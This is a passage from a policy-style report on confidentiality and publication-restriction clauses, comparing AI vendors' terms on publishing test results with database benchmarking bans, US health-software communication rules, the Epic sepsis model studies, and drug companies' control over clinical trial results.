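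Small Datum (2021), a blog about databases, explains that under the replacement clause, anyone who publishes benchmark results for Databricks must let Databricks publish results for their products. Snowflake responded with its own test, which it said anyone could repeat by signing up, spending about $300 and clicking a few buttons. Customers who doubted either company could now check the results themselves, but a DeWitt clause would have barred them from sharing what they found.

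A customer who reads only a vendor's main agreement can miss such a clause, because it may be in a separate acceptable use policy. Small Datum found none in Snowflake's terms of service as of 1 November 2021, but Cube reports that Snowflake followed Databricks with a similar change to its acceptable use policy. Dicken writes in *Transparency in benchmarking* that PlanetScale, another database company, also used to keep its ban in its acceptable use policy.

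SingleStore dropped its clause too. Oracle and Microsoft do not appear to have announced a similar change for their databases.

AWS had reciprocal terms before Databricks. Small Datum (2020) quotes a version from January 2020 in which a customer who published benchmarks had to let AWS test the customer's own products "irrespective of any restrictions" in the terms for those products. If a database company banned benchmarks of its own software but published a test showing that it beat Amazon's, AWS could test the company's database and publish the result despite the ban. The blogger, who is not a lawyer, compares this to copyleft licences, which require people who use shared code to share their own changes on the same terms.

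The reciprocity condition places no burden on ordinary customers. A hospital that publishes a test of an AWS model has no competing model for AWS to test in return. The condition only matters to companies that sell technology, which are also the testers most likely to benefit from a bad result.

### What AI customers may publish

AI developers' terms now vary as much as the database makers' did. The terms of AWS, Google and SpaceXSI differ considerably on whether a customer may publish one bad answer or a measured failure rate.

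| Terms | One bad answer | A measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, finished services | Doubtful, because customers may not "make any other public communication" about their use | Yes, if others can repeat the test and AWS may test the customer's products |
| AWS, betas | No, "Test Observations" are for internal evaluation only | No |
| Google, generative AI previews | No, unless Google agrees or has exempted the model | Unclear, but the customer could not show the "Generated Output" behind it |
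| SpaceXSI, Grok for business | Arguably yes, because the customer owns the outputs | No, "performance information" is confidential |

An AWS customer takes less risk by publishing a full benchmark than an anecdote, and the reverse is true for a Grok customer. The benchmark is far more useful to anyone choosing an AI system, because every system gives some bad answers and the buyer needs to know how many.

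xAI's old ban on benchmarking Grok was stricter than Microsoft's DeWitt clause, since it forbade the test itself as well as publication. But SpaceXSI's decision to drop it changed little for the public, because customers still have to keep the results to themselves.

These are standard terms, but a large bank or hospital group can negotiate its own. Outsiders rarely see those negotiated terms, so they can't tell how many of the biggest customers are free to publish.

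### Hospital software and the Cures Act

Hospitals had the same trouble with electronic health records, the software staff use to look up test results, order drugs and write notes. A badly designed screen can lead a doctor to order the wrong dose. The clearest way to warn other hospitals is to show them the screen, but vendors often treated screenshots as confidential or as their intellectual property.

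In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, concluded in *Health IT and Patient Safety* that such contract terms discouraged users from sharing what they knew about unsafe software. It recommended that the government make sure vendors let them share it. In September 2015 Darius Tahir reported in Politico on 11 contracts between hospitals and six of the largest vendors, which he had obtained through public-records requests. All but one, he wrote, had a clause that could keep large amounts of information from the public. Vendors replied that the clauses were aimed only at breaches of intellectual property and that they rarely invoked them, but a clause that is never invoked can still stop a cautious doctor from posting a screenshot.

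Congress dealt with the problem in the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in late 2016. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies health record software, and hospitals rely on certified products to take part in some Medicare programmes. The Act set seven conditions that developers must meet for certification. One of these, the communications condition, limits developers' power to silence people. ONC wrote the detailed rule, 45 CFR 170.403, in 2020.

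### What the federal rule protects

Under the rule, a developer may not restrict communications about six subjects. eCFR's *Communications*, the official online text, lists them as the software's usability, its security, its ability to exchange data with other systems, users' experiences with it, how they have used it, and the developer's business practices in exchanging health records. The rule covers any "practice" that restricts such communications, not only contracts. A developer that threatened to withdraw support from a hospital over a conference talk on one of these subjects would probably violate it.

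The strongest protection covers disclosures required by law and reports to certain bodies. If a nurse notices that a medication screen sometimes shows yesterday's dose, for example, the developer may not stop the nurse from reporting the hazard to a government agency, a hospital accreditor or a patient safety organisation, which collects and analyses such reports. The nurse may include "any information whatsoever", even trade secrets. The same protection applies to reports to government agencies about cyberattacks or unlawful practices, and to complaints to ONC that the developer has broken its certification conditions.

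The nurse may also show the screen at a conference or post it online, but here the developer can set some limits:

- It can insist that nobody alters a screenshot except to annotate or resize it, and that people share no more screenshots than they need to make the point.
- It can limit video to faults that a still image cannot show, such as a screen that freezes.
- It can forbid people to reveal parts of the software that users do not see.
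- It can protect its intellectual property, but only as far as necessary, and not against a display that would count as fair use under copyright law.
- It can restrict its own employees and contractors.

Under the rule, a developer may forbid testers to disclose what they learned solely from testing an unreleased product. Once the developer puts the product on the market, it must let them discuss the six subjects, within the same limits. AWS's beta testers, by comparison, stay bound to confidentiality for years after release.

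Under the US rule for hospital software, a developer cannot stop a tester from reporting a hazard to a government agency, even before release. Regulators of Tesla's driver-assistance beta wanted its testers to have the same freedom, but could only call the company's NDA unacceptable. A similar rule for cars would have met their main objection without requiring Tesla to let testers talk to journalists.

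If anyone copies the rule for AI and keeps the exception for contractors, a developer could hire its red teamers and outside evaluators as contractors and then restrict everything they say in public. They would keep only the right to make the specially protected reports.

Developers may not make, renew or enforce a contract that breaks the rule. If a contract from before July 2020 contains an unlawful clause, the developer must remove it when the two sides next amend or renew the contract. Until then, the developer must send the customer a notice every year promising not to enforce the clause. The *Communication Condition of Certification Notice* from ModMed, one vendor, lists the six subjects for its customers and refers them to the federal rule for details, which few busy clinicians are likely to look up.

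The rule also binds only developers. A hospital that bought its software from someone else can still forbid its doctors to post screenshots or speak to reporters. But a hospital that develops its own certified software may not silence the employees who use it.

ONC's rule does not mention AI. ONC's *The Communications Condition of Certification* (2022) explains that the rule applies only to developers' practices with respect to certified health IT. The rule should therefore cover a model that the vendor supplies as part of a certified record system. But a company that sells an uncertified AI note-taker directly to a clinic can presumably still use terms like those for Grok.

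Accuracy is not one of the six subjects either. But a doctor who describes alerts that came too late is plainly describing an experience of using the software, and a failure rate over thousands of patients summarizes many such experiences. A vendor could dispute that a failure rate counts as user experience, and no court or ONC decision seems to have settled the question. The vendor could more easily argue that users do not see a model's formula. So a hospital could probably publish how many patients a model had missed, but perhaps not the part of the formula that explained why.

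### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of an AI tool in hospital software involved sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Patients do better if they get antibiotics early. Epic, the largest supplier of hospital record systems in the US, built a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes from data such as vital signs and lab results. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by 2021.

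Epic told customers that the model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked this figure and published the results in JAMA Internal Medicine in June 2021. They took 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019 and used clinical criteria to identify the 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis. They looked at the model's scores from before the sepsis began. They counted each stay once and found an AUC of 0.63.

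To see what this would mean on a ward, they counted an alert whenever the score reached 6, a threshold within the range that Epic recommended. Their published totals give this table:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552). Staff would still have received alerts for 18% of all hospital stays, and only 12% of those alerts would have been right. A warning would have been most useful for patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time, but the model flagged only 183 of them, or 7% of all patients with sepsis.

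Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from how performance was measured. When Wong and colleagues tested whether each score predicted sepsis within the next few hours to a day, the AUC was 0.72 to 0.76, close to the bottom of Epic's range. But that measure counts the same patient many times. The 0.63 figure is more useful to a doctor who wants to know whether the model will catch a patient's sepsis at some point during the stay.

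Epic replied that the study was hypothetical and left out the tuning hospitals need to do before using the model. It also pointed out that customers could see the model's formula and accuracy figures. The point about tuning is only partly convincing. A hospital can choose a lower threshold to catch more cases, but it will also get more false alarms. This does not change the AUC, which takes every threshold into account. To improve the AUC, a hospital or Epic would have to change the model itself.

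In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. This was a sensible response to the criticism, but it makes one hospital's results a weaker guide to another's, because each may now have a somewhat different model.

Later tests of the original model gave mixed results. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth in Cleveland, published in Critical Care Medicine in 2022. Patients whose doctors and pharmacists saw the model's alerts got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. An inaccurate alert can evidently still be useful if it makes staff look at the right patient sooner.

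Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, were more critical in NEJM AI in 2024. They suspected that some of the model's apparent accuracy in predicting sepsis came from picking up on what doctors had already done, such as ordering tests for infection. In about 77,000 hospital stays, the AUC was 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded scores from after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis, the model did no better than chance.

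Nothing in the published record suggests that Epic's contract delayed the Michigan study or removed anything from it. Tellen Bennett and colleagues in Colorado had posted their own comparison of the model with an older warning system in February 2019, more than a year before ONC issued the communications rule. So at least one Epic customer could publish a test without the rule.

Wong and colleagues had a different complaint about secrecy, that hundreds of hospitals were using a proprietary model about which very little was public. Epic's accuracy figures were in documents for its customers, and outsiders could not check them without a hospital's data. No one knows how many other hospitals measured the model and kept the results to themselves, or whether a contract was the reason. Most probably never measured it, since a study like Michigan's takes statisticians, clinicians and a lot of time.

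### The rule changes of 2025 and 2026

From January 2025, ONC required developers of certified software that came with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to make 31 facts about the tool available to users. These "source attributes" included who had built and paid for the tool, which patients it was meant for, its known risks, its training data and how well it had performed in validation. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that ONC called these "AI model card" requirements. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. The facts went to users, not the public, but a hospital could at least compare the developer's claims with its own results.

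On 28 October 2026, ONC published a final rule, HTI-5, that removes these duties from 28 December. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that developers will also no longer face federal checks on whether they monitor models for declining performance over time.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and for anti-discrimination rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) accepts the first point but argues that the cards were for the hospital committee that decides whether to switch the tool on, which has time to read about training data, unlike a doctor on a night shift. Nonalgorithmic adds that many of these tools fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's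 review of medical devices, which also weakens ONC's third argument. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal.

The communications rule seems to have survived all this. In August 2026 the official text showed no amendment after November 2020, so ONC's 2025 changes had not altered it. Those changes concerned certification standards, and the government issued them inside a rule on Medicare payments to hospitals, as AAMC's *HHS ASTP/ONC Finalizes New Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* explains. The table of contents in ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the HTI-5 rule itself, lists five conditions for developers that the rule covers, and communications is not among them. ONC could have narrowed the details of the communications condition but could not have abolished it, because Congress put it in the Cures Act.

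Hospitals therefore lose their right to information about a tool, though they can still talk about it. Nonalgorithmic advises them to demand the 31 facts in their purchase contracts, and again with each update. A large hospital group may well get them, but the vendor can ask for confidentiality in return. The communications rule lets vendors restrict disclosure of things that users don't see on the screen, and training data and validation methods mostly fall into that category. Hospitals may learn how a vendor tested a model but be unable to tell each other.

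### Whether customers now report more faults

Nobody appears to have measured whether the communications rule led to more public reports of faults. The research on state limits to employment NDAs used millions of Glassdoor reviews from before and after the laws changed. A similar study of hospital software would need many fault reports from the years around 2020, ideally for both certified and uncertified products so that researchers could compare the two. The pandemic would complicate the comparison because it changed how hospitals used their software and how much time staff had to report faults.

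The rule's effect is probably modest. It has removed a legal threat, but clinicians may not know this, may fear the hospital more than the vendor, and gain little from writing up a software fault. The hospital also has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the vendor, whatever the contract allows, because it depends on its record system at all hours and replacing it would be very expensive.

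A recent Medicare case shows how much a customer can choose to keep quiet. In a pilot programme called WISeR, six companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance. In the first three months, the agency that runs Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six over late decisions, apparently inaccurate denials and an online portal that was not ready. It did not announce the demands. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the records through a lawsuit and released them in October 2026, Nonalgorithmic reports.

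The records also contain the kind of figure that vendors' confidentiality terms usually cover. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the total rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. Reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). The programme requires a human review, so these were not all wrongful denials. But patients and doctors have good reason to want the figure, because the companies earn part of their pay from the savings on treatments that Medicare does not cover. They got it because the customer was a government agency subject to public-records law. A private insurer could have kept the same results confidential.

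## Contracts that let drug companies control trial results

Contracts like OpenAI's, which let a company approve what its testers publish, were common in drug research decades earlier. In a typical industry trial, the company, known as the sponsor, pays university doctors to recruit patients, treat them and record what happens. The doctors follow a protocol, which sets out how the trial will run, and an ethics committee must approve it before they start. The doctors usually also sign a contract with the sponsor, and the committee may never see it. Either document can restrict what the doctors publish.

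### Betty Dong's thyroid study

Synthroid is a brand of levothyroxine, a synthetic hormone for people whose thyroid gland makes too little. By the late 1980s it dominated the market, helped by its manufacturer's claim that competing versions were not equivalent. In 1987 the manufacturer, Flint Laboratories, asked Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) to test this claim. The year before, Dong had published a letter that favoured Synthroid, and both sides expected the new study to favour it too, according to *Thyroid Storm*, an editorial in the medical journal JAMA (Rennie, 1997). The contract she signed in 1988 made her data confidential and "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint. She thought this wording was routine.

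The study cost the company $250,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say* (1997). Dong and her colleagues gave 22 women four levothyroxine products in random order, each for at least six weeks, and measured the hormone in their blood. By the end of 1990 they had found that the four products were equivalent. They estimated that switching from Synthroid to the others could save $356 million a year.

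Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years attacking the study's choice of patients, laboratory tests and statistics. Two university investigations found only minor problems, and JAMA accepted the paper in November 1994. A university lawyer had earlier told Dong that the clause was unlikely to cause trouble, but a new lawyer advised her to withdraw the paper and warned that the university would not defend the authors if Boots sued. She withdrew it 12 days before publication. Boots was about to sell its drug business, which the chemical company BASF bought for $1.4 billion in March 1995.

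In July 1995, while the clause kept Dong's analysis out of print, company employees published an analysis of the same data that reached the opposite conclusion. They did not acknowledge the people who had done the study.

Carter Eckert, the president of the business, defended blocking what he called "a flawed study that would have put millions of patients at risk". The company denied threatening to sue. Its scientific objection had some substance. Rennie concedes that an important hormone measurement differed between products in individual patients, which could matter to someone switching brands. *Impact of Switching Between Different Brands of Levothyroxine* recounts that in 2004 three professional groups questioned the US regulator's method of judging whether levothyroxine products are equivalent. But doctors could not weigh Dong's evidence against the objections until they could read her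 study.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) eventually sided with Dong on one point. In a July 1995 letter, Knoll, the BASF subsidiary that now sold Synthroid, stated that it knew of no study meeting certain demanding criteria. The FDA wrote to Knoll in November 1996 that Dong's study met those criteria and that Knoll had not disclosed the results. The FDA also concluded that Knoll had misbranded Synthroid.

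Knoll relented that month, after pressure from the FDA and an exposé in the Wall Street Journal. JAMA published the paper in April 1997, more than six years after Dong sent Boots the results. Knoll apologised for blocking it but still rejected its conclusions. Rennie was a deputy editor of JAMA and worked at UCSF, so he was not a neutral judge of the company's motives. However, he had not known the researchers before, and he quotes the clause and much of the correspondence.

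The clause also affected a debate at the American Thyroid Association over whether to send Knoll a letter asking it to allow publication. The association received more than 60% of its commercial sponsorship from Knoll. Dong's senior co-author stayed away from the debate, partly because the contract forbade him to discuss the study. The members narrowly voted against sending the letter.

### Nancy Olivieri's deferiprone trials

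People with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, often need regular transfusions, which overload their organs with iron. In the early 1990s the standard drug for removing the iron required hours on an infusion pump every day. Nancy Olivieri, a specialist at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, was studying deferiprone, an alternative that patients take by mouth. The manufacturer Apotex agreed to sponsor her trials.

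In April 1993 Olivieri and her colleague Gideon Koren signed a contract for a trial comparing the two drugs. They had to keep all their findings secret during the contract and for a year afterwards, and could publish nothing without Apotex's written approval. They could tell a regulator, but only "for the purpose of obtaining regulatory approval". The protocol for the same trial was much less restrictive, as CAUT's *The Olivieri Report* (2001) points out. It let Apotex review publications but not stop them. The hospital's ethics board approved the protocol, but neither the hospital nor the university formally approved the contract. (CAUT is the Canadian Association of University Teachers, which published the findings of a committee of inquiry into the case.)

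Checking the contract would probably have changed nothing. The committee concluded that the university or the hospital would have approved it, because the University of Toronto's policy allowed sponsors to ban publication for 12 months after a project ended.

By early 1996, Olivieri had found signs that deferiprone was losing its effect in 12 of 19 patients in a separate, long-term trial. Michael Spino of Apotex disagreed and thought that about three quarters of the patients were responding adequately. The chair of the ethics board told Olivieri to inform the patients. On 20 May she sent the board new consent forms, with a copy to Apotex. Four days later Apotex ended both trials in Toronto and threatened legal action if she disclosed the risk.

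Spino said in June that Apotex "could not allow such information to be transmitted to patients" because it would misinform them. In 1998 Apotex gave regulators a different main reason, that Olivieri had broken the trial protocols. The committee found this unconvincing, partly because, until the new consent forms arrived, Apotex had been negotiating to extend one of the trials.

In the committee's view, Olivieri needed only reasonable grounds to believe there was a risk, not proof, before telling patients. Patients need to know about such a risk to decide whether to stay in the trial. This is a strong argument, because patients can also be told that the sponsor disagrees. An English group supported Olivieri's finding later in 1996, when it reported that deferiprone alone kept iron at a safe level in only a minority of patients.

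Apotex had no contractual basis for its threats over these data. The long-term trial had its own contract, signed in October 1995, which contained no confidentiality clause and replaced any earlier agreement about those patients. The terms of this contract played no part in the dispute as it developed. Olivieri informed her patients despite the threats and presented her findings at a conference, but her lawyer advised her not to speak to Rennie for his editorial. Her last legal proceedings with the head of Apotex ended in a settlement in late 2014, according to Consilium Scientific's *Nancy F. Olivieri, MD*.

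More than 60 countries had approved deferiprone by 2017, according to Apotex's *Canadian scientists honored for role in breakthrough drug* (2017). Canada approved it in 2015 for patients whose existing treatment was inadequate, according to ApoPharma (2015), the Apotex business that sold it. These approvals are evidence that deferiprone helps some patients, but they don't settle what patients should have been told in 1996.

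The two inquiries into Olivieri's conduct also disagreed. A review that the hospital set up in 1998 faulted her for not reporting a second risk, possible liver damage, to the ethics board. The later committee found that this review had relied on incorrect testimony. CAUT had intervened in the dispute on Olivieri's behalf, so both reviews came from bodies with a stake in it.

### How common the clauses were

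Ethics committee files give a better idea of how often companies had such rights. For *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (2016), Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues examined protocols that six committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of the 647 protocols for randomised trials with industry involvement, 456 mentioned a publication agreement. In 393 of these (86%), the company could disapprove or at least review what the researchers wanted to publish. Another 39 imposed no limits, and 24 referred to separate documents that Kasenda's team could not see.

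"Disapprove or at least review" covers both a veto, which lets a company block publication, and weaker rights, such as 30 days to read a paper and suggest corrections. Kasenda and colleagues originally recorded the two separately but merged them after a peer reviewer's comment, because the wording in many protocols was too ambiguous to classify reliably. It is therefore unclear how many of the 393 protocols gave the company a veto.

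Other studies add only a little evidence. Kasenda and colleagues cite earlier work by Gøtzsche and colleagues on 88 Danish protocols, which found that sponsors could have prevented publication in half of the trials. *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* covers 69 trials and lists three in which the sponsor had to approve the manuscript and five in which it had to review or comment. But in 56 others an employee of the sponsor was a co-author, so the company could influence the paper without a formal veto.

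Protocols can also understate a company's power. The protocol for Olivieri's 1993 trial mentioned only a right to review, although the contract gave the company a veto. Kasenda and colleagues saw no contracts, so they could have missed vetoes like this one.

They then compared the protocols with the journal articles. Of the 432 trials whose agreement they could read, 268 had led to a full article.

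| Right in the protocol | Article reported a company right | Article implied no limits | Article did not mention an agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company could disapprove or review | 45 | 18 | 177 | 240 |
| No limits | 1 | 7 | 20 | 28 |
| All | 46 | 25 | 197 | 268 |

The agreement was not mentioned in 197 articles, or 74%. Another 18 implied that the authors were free to publish, although the protocol gave the company a say. A doctor who wanted to discount results that a sponsor had approved could seldom have identified them.

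It is less clear whether the clauses kept results from being published. The team found articles for 61% of the trials in which a company had such a right and 72% of those without limits. The gap is in the expected direction, but only 39 trials had no limits, so it could easily be due to chance. Most of those 39 were also run by academic researchers, not companies. Kasenda and colleagues did not ask researchers whether a sponsor had ever used its rights, and they say they cannot estimate the clauses' effect.

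A survey gives a rough idea of how often scientists delayed unwelcome results. Rennie describes the survey, by Blumenthal and colleagues, in which 410 of about 2,100 life scientists reported holding back results for more than six months. Of these, 28% wanted to slow the spread of "undesired results", which is about 5% of everyone surveyed. It isn't clear how many of them were acting on a sponsor's wishes.

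### Danish trials from 2012 and 2013

More recent protocols contained similar limits. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, used freedom of information requests to obtain documents on 42 trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in late 2012 and early 2013. Companies fully sponsored 32 of the trials. The documents for 29 of these explicitly restricted the researchers' right to publish, and those for the other three were unclear. Only one of the ten partly sponsored trials had such limits.

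This study also separated the kinds of restriction, which Kasenda and colleagues could not do. Across all 42 trials:

- sponsors could review publications in 30;
- researchers could not publish for a set period in 22;
- sponsors could delay publication in 21;
- researchers had to comply with the sponsor's comments in 13.

When researchers must act on a sponsor's comments, the sponsor nearly has a veto, because it can demand changes they cannot accept. In 14 trials, the sponsor could comment but the researchers did not have to comply, which is much easier to defend.

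None of the consent forms for the 30 restricted trials told patients about the restrictions. People often join trials partly to help future patients, and Paludan-Müller and colleagues argue that participants should know if a company can restrict what others learn from the trial. The researchers would prefer to ban such restrictions in research on volunteers.

The sample is small, and the researchers had to leave out many trials they could not find in public registers. But the share with restrictions was about the same as in earlier Danish samples, where restrictions applied to 40 of 44 industry trials approved in 1994 and 1995 and 41 of 44 approved in 2004. No comparable count seems to exist for trials approved since 2013, so it is unclear whether these clauses are still as common. To get the documents, Paludan-Müller and colleagues had to sign confidentiality agreements, so they could not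 publish detailed examples of the clauses.

### The sponsors' reasons

Some limits protect patents. A company may lose the right to patent an invention if a researcher describes it before the company applies, which justifies a short delay in publication. The University of California's policy at the time of Dong's dispute allowed a sponsor 30 days to comment and another 60 if it was filing for a patent.

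Sponsors also want to keep individual hospitals from publishing partial results. Nearly all the Danish trials took place at several sites, and a hospital with 20 of a trial's 600 patients could easily find a benefit or harm that disappears in the full data. Kasenda and colleagues accept this reason too, but only until the main results are out. It doesn't justify a permanent ban, or one that continues if the sponsor never publishes the main results.

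Boots and Apotex gave accuracy as their reason, which can be difficult for an outsider to assess. In a trial of an HIV treatment, the sponsor wanted UCSF researchers to add its own analysis of 250 patients, which showed a steeper fall in the virus among those who got the drug. The researchers had used the method they specified in advance and found no significant difference, according to UCSF (2000). The protocol was useful evidence because it recorded the method before anyone knew the result. The researchers published despite the company's objections. In the legal battle that followed, the university filed a counterclaim, a much firmer response than Dong had received.

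California Healthline's *New York Times Looks at Contracts That Restrict Access to Research Data* reports that drug makers have also argued that they own the data because they pay for the trial. Payment may give a company a claim to use the data, but it is a weaker argument for hiding them, since patients took the risks and public universities often supplied the staff.

### What universities and journals changed

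Many universities tightened their rules after these disputes. The University of Toronto and its teaching hospitals announced in March 2001 that they would prohibit clauses that could stop a researcher from disclosing risks. *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* finds that most American and Canadian research universities now have written policies that allow only limited delays, usually under six months.

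American Medical News (2005) reports on a 2004 survey of administrators who negotiated trial contracts at US medical schools. Of these administrators, 93% said they would not let a sponsor block publication, but 96% would accept a time-limited review. Both answers are compatible with the figures from Kasenda and colleagues, because their 393 protocols would include any that allowed only a brief review. But 60% of the administrators felt pressure from the competition for research money, including pressure to compromise on contract wording. In 1997, Rennie wrote that institutions and researchers worried about research money going to more compliant places.

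The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, advises researchers to avoid agreements that interfere with their access to all the data or their freedom to analyse and publish them independently. Several leading journals also require authors to disclose the sponsor's role. Kasenda and colleagues quote another proposal, that editors check protocols or contracts and reject papers if the sponsor has claimed control over publication.

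These rules depend on authors describing their agreements truthfully, and the 18 contradictory articles show that they did not always do so. Half of the articles in that study were from 2007 or earlier, so reporting may have improved since. More fundamentally, a journal can act only on a paper it receives, and a sponsor with a veto can stop researchers from submitting one. Even though JAMA had Dong's paper ready to print, its rules on unpublished work prevented the editors from discussing it after she withdrew it.

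The approval that OpenAI requires from some evaluators resembles the clause Dong signed, though METR's published notes disclose more about that approval than most of the 268 journal articles disclosed about their restrictions. In drug trials, a university can refuse a clause on behalf of its researchers, and doctors have a duty to their patients that may conflict with a sponsor's demand for silence. An independent AI evaluator usually has no institution to refuse a clause for it and no patients to warn. Ethics committees also keep the protocols they approve, so researchers could count the restrictions years later. No similar body collects AI evaluators' contracts, so outsiders cannot count how many give the developer a veto.

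## What trial registration and results reporting changed

Ethics committees' files show what companies had the right to withhold. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues checked how much had actually gone unpublished for antidepressants. They looked for a journal article on each of 74 trials, which covered 12 antidepressants that the FDA had approved since 1987.

The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, meaning that the drug clearly beat a placebo on the trial's main measure. According to the summary in *Reporting bias in medical research* (McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues, 2010), journals published 37 of those 38. Of the other 36 trials, whose results were negative or questionable, 22 were never published and 11 appeared in articles that made the result look positive.

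| FDA's judgement | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| All | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%. The true figure was 38 of 74, or 51%. Unpublished trials explain about half of that gap, and misleading articles explain the rest. If authors had accurately reported all 14 published trials in the second row, the doctor would have found 37 positive trials out of 51, or 73%.

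The older antidepressants did work better than placebo on average, but the journals exaggerated the benefit by about a third. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, a follow-up by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), put the average benefit over placebo at 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data.

Company vetoes are only one possible reason for the missing trials. McGauran and colleagues cite a follow-up of studies that US ethics committees had approved, in which journals had rejected only 6 of the 124 that remained unpublished. In surveys, researchers who had not submitted a paper most often mentioned negative results or a lack of interest, time or money. A ban on publication clauses would not have got those studies published.

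### Why the FDA's files made the count possible

Unlike the reader of the invented AI pilots, Turner's team had a list of the trials that existed. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the US must give the FDA the results of all its phase 2 and phase 3 trials, which test whether the drug works in patients. The FDA also receives the protocol before each trial begins, so the company can't quietly drop a trial or change its main measure after seeing the results. When the FDA approves a drug, it publishes its reviewers' assessments. Turner's team started from these assessments and searched the journals for matching articles.

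These files have gaps. When Kirsch and colleagues asked the FDA for data on six antidepressants, it did not disclose data from 9 of the 47 relevant trials. None of the nine had shown a significant benefit. However, the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) had data from four of them on its website.

GSK had agreed to set up an online register to settle a lawsuit. New York's attorney general, whose office also sued Network Associates over its ban on reviews, alleged that GSK had published favourable results on the use of its antidepressant paroxetine in children and concealed unfavourable ones. The company had run at least five trials in children and teenagers but published only one, which had mixed results. The others did not show that the drug worked, and they suggested a possible increase in the risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The settlement required GSK to post summary results for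 every study it sponsored after a set date.

The files Turner used come from the packages that the FDA releases when it approves a drug, so they also leave out drugs that never reached the market. If a company gave up on a drug after several bad trials, those trials would not appear in the count.

### From a journal rule to a legal duty

Congress ordered a public register of clinical trials in 1997. The National Library of Medicine opened it as ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000, but the law covered few trials and registrations came in slowly.

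Medical journals gave companies a stronger reason to register their trials. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its member journals would publish only trials registered in advance, and the policy took effect in 2005. Companies couldn't know beforehand which trials would succeed, so to be able to publish the successes, they also had to register the trials that later failed. Turner and colleagues note that the rate of registration rose by 73% in five months.

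The rule did not bind sponsors that did not want to publish, and it required only that a trial be registered, not that its results be reported. Journals also enforced it unevenly. Many did not require registration and others accepted it late, according to *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* (de Vries, Roest and colleagues, 2018).

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007, usually called FDAAA, made registration a legal duty for many more trials and added a duty to post results. A detailed rule took effect in January 2017. Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, explain the system from the FDA's side. Its main terms are these:

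- The law covers trials that give participants a drug, biological product or medical device regulated by the FDA. It leaves out phase 1 trials (small early studies, mostly of safety), feasibility studies of devices, studies that only observe patients, and trials of behavioural treatments such as psychotherapy.
- The trial must be in the register within 21 days of enrolling its first patient.
- Summary results are generally due within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the main measure. A sponsor that is seeking approval for a new product or a new use can extend this to two years, and any responsible party can request more time for good cause or a waiver.
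- One "responsible party" has to do all this. It is usually the sponsor, though the sponsor may pass the role to the lead investigator.

At first, FDAAA required trial results to be reported only for approved products. Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) explains that the requirement now covers good and bad results alike, whether or not the FDA approves the product. The register can therefore include the abandoned drugs that were missing from Turner's count.

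If results are missing, the FDA can act in steps, which it set out in a letter from the FDA to the drug company Duchesnay in March 2026:

1. It sends a Pre-Notice of Noncompliance and begins a further review 30 days later.
2. If it decides that the party has broken the law, it may send a Notice of Noncompliance, which it also publishes.
3. It can then seek a civil penalty of up to $10,000. If the party has still not complied 30 days after the notice, it can add up to $10,000 for each further day. (These are the amounts in the statute, and the government raises them every year for inflation.)

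The FDA can also seek an injunction or a criminal prosecution, and the government can withhold federal research funding.

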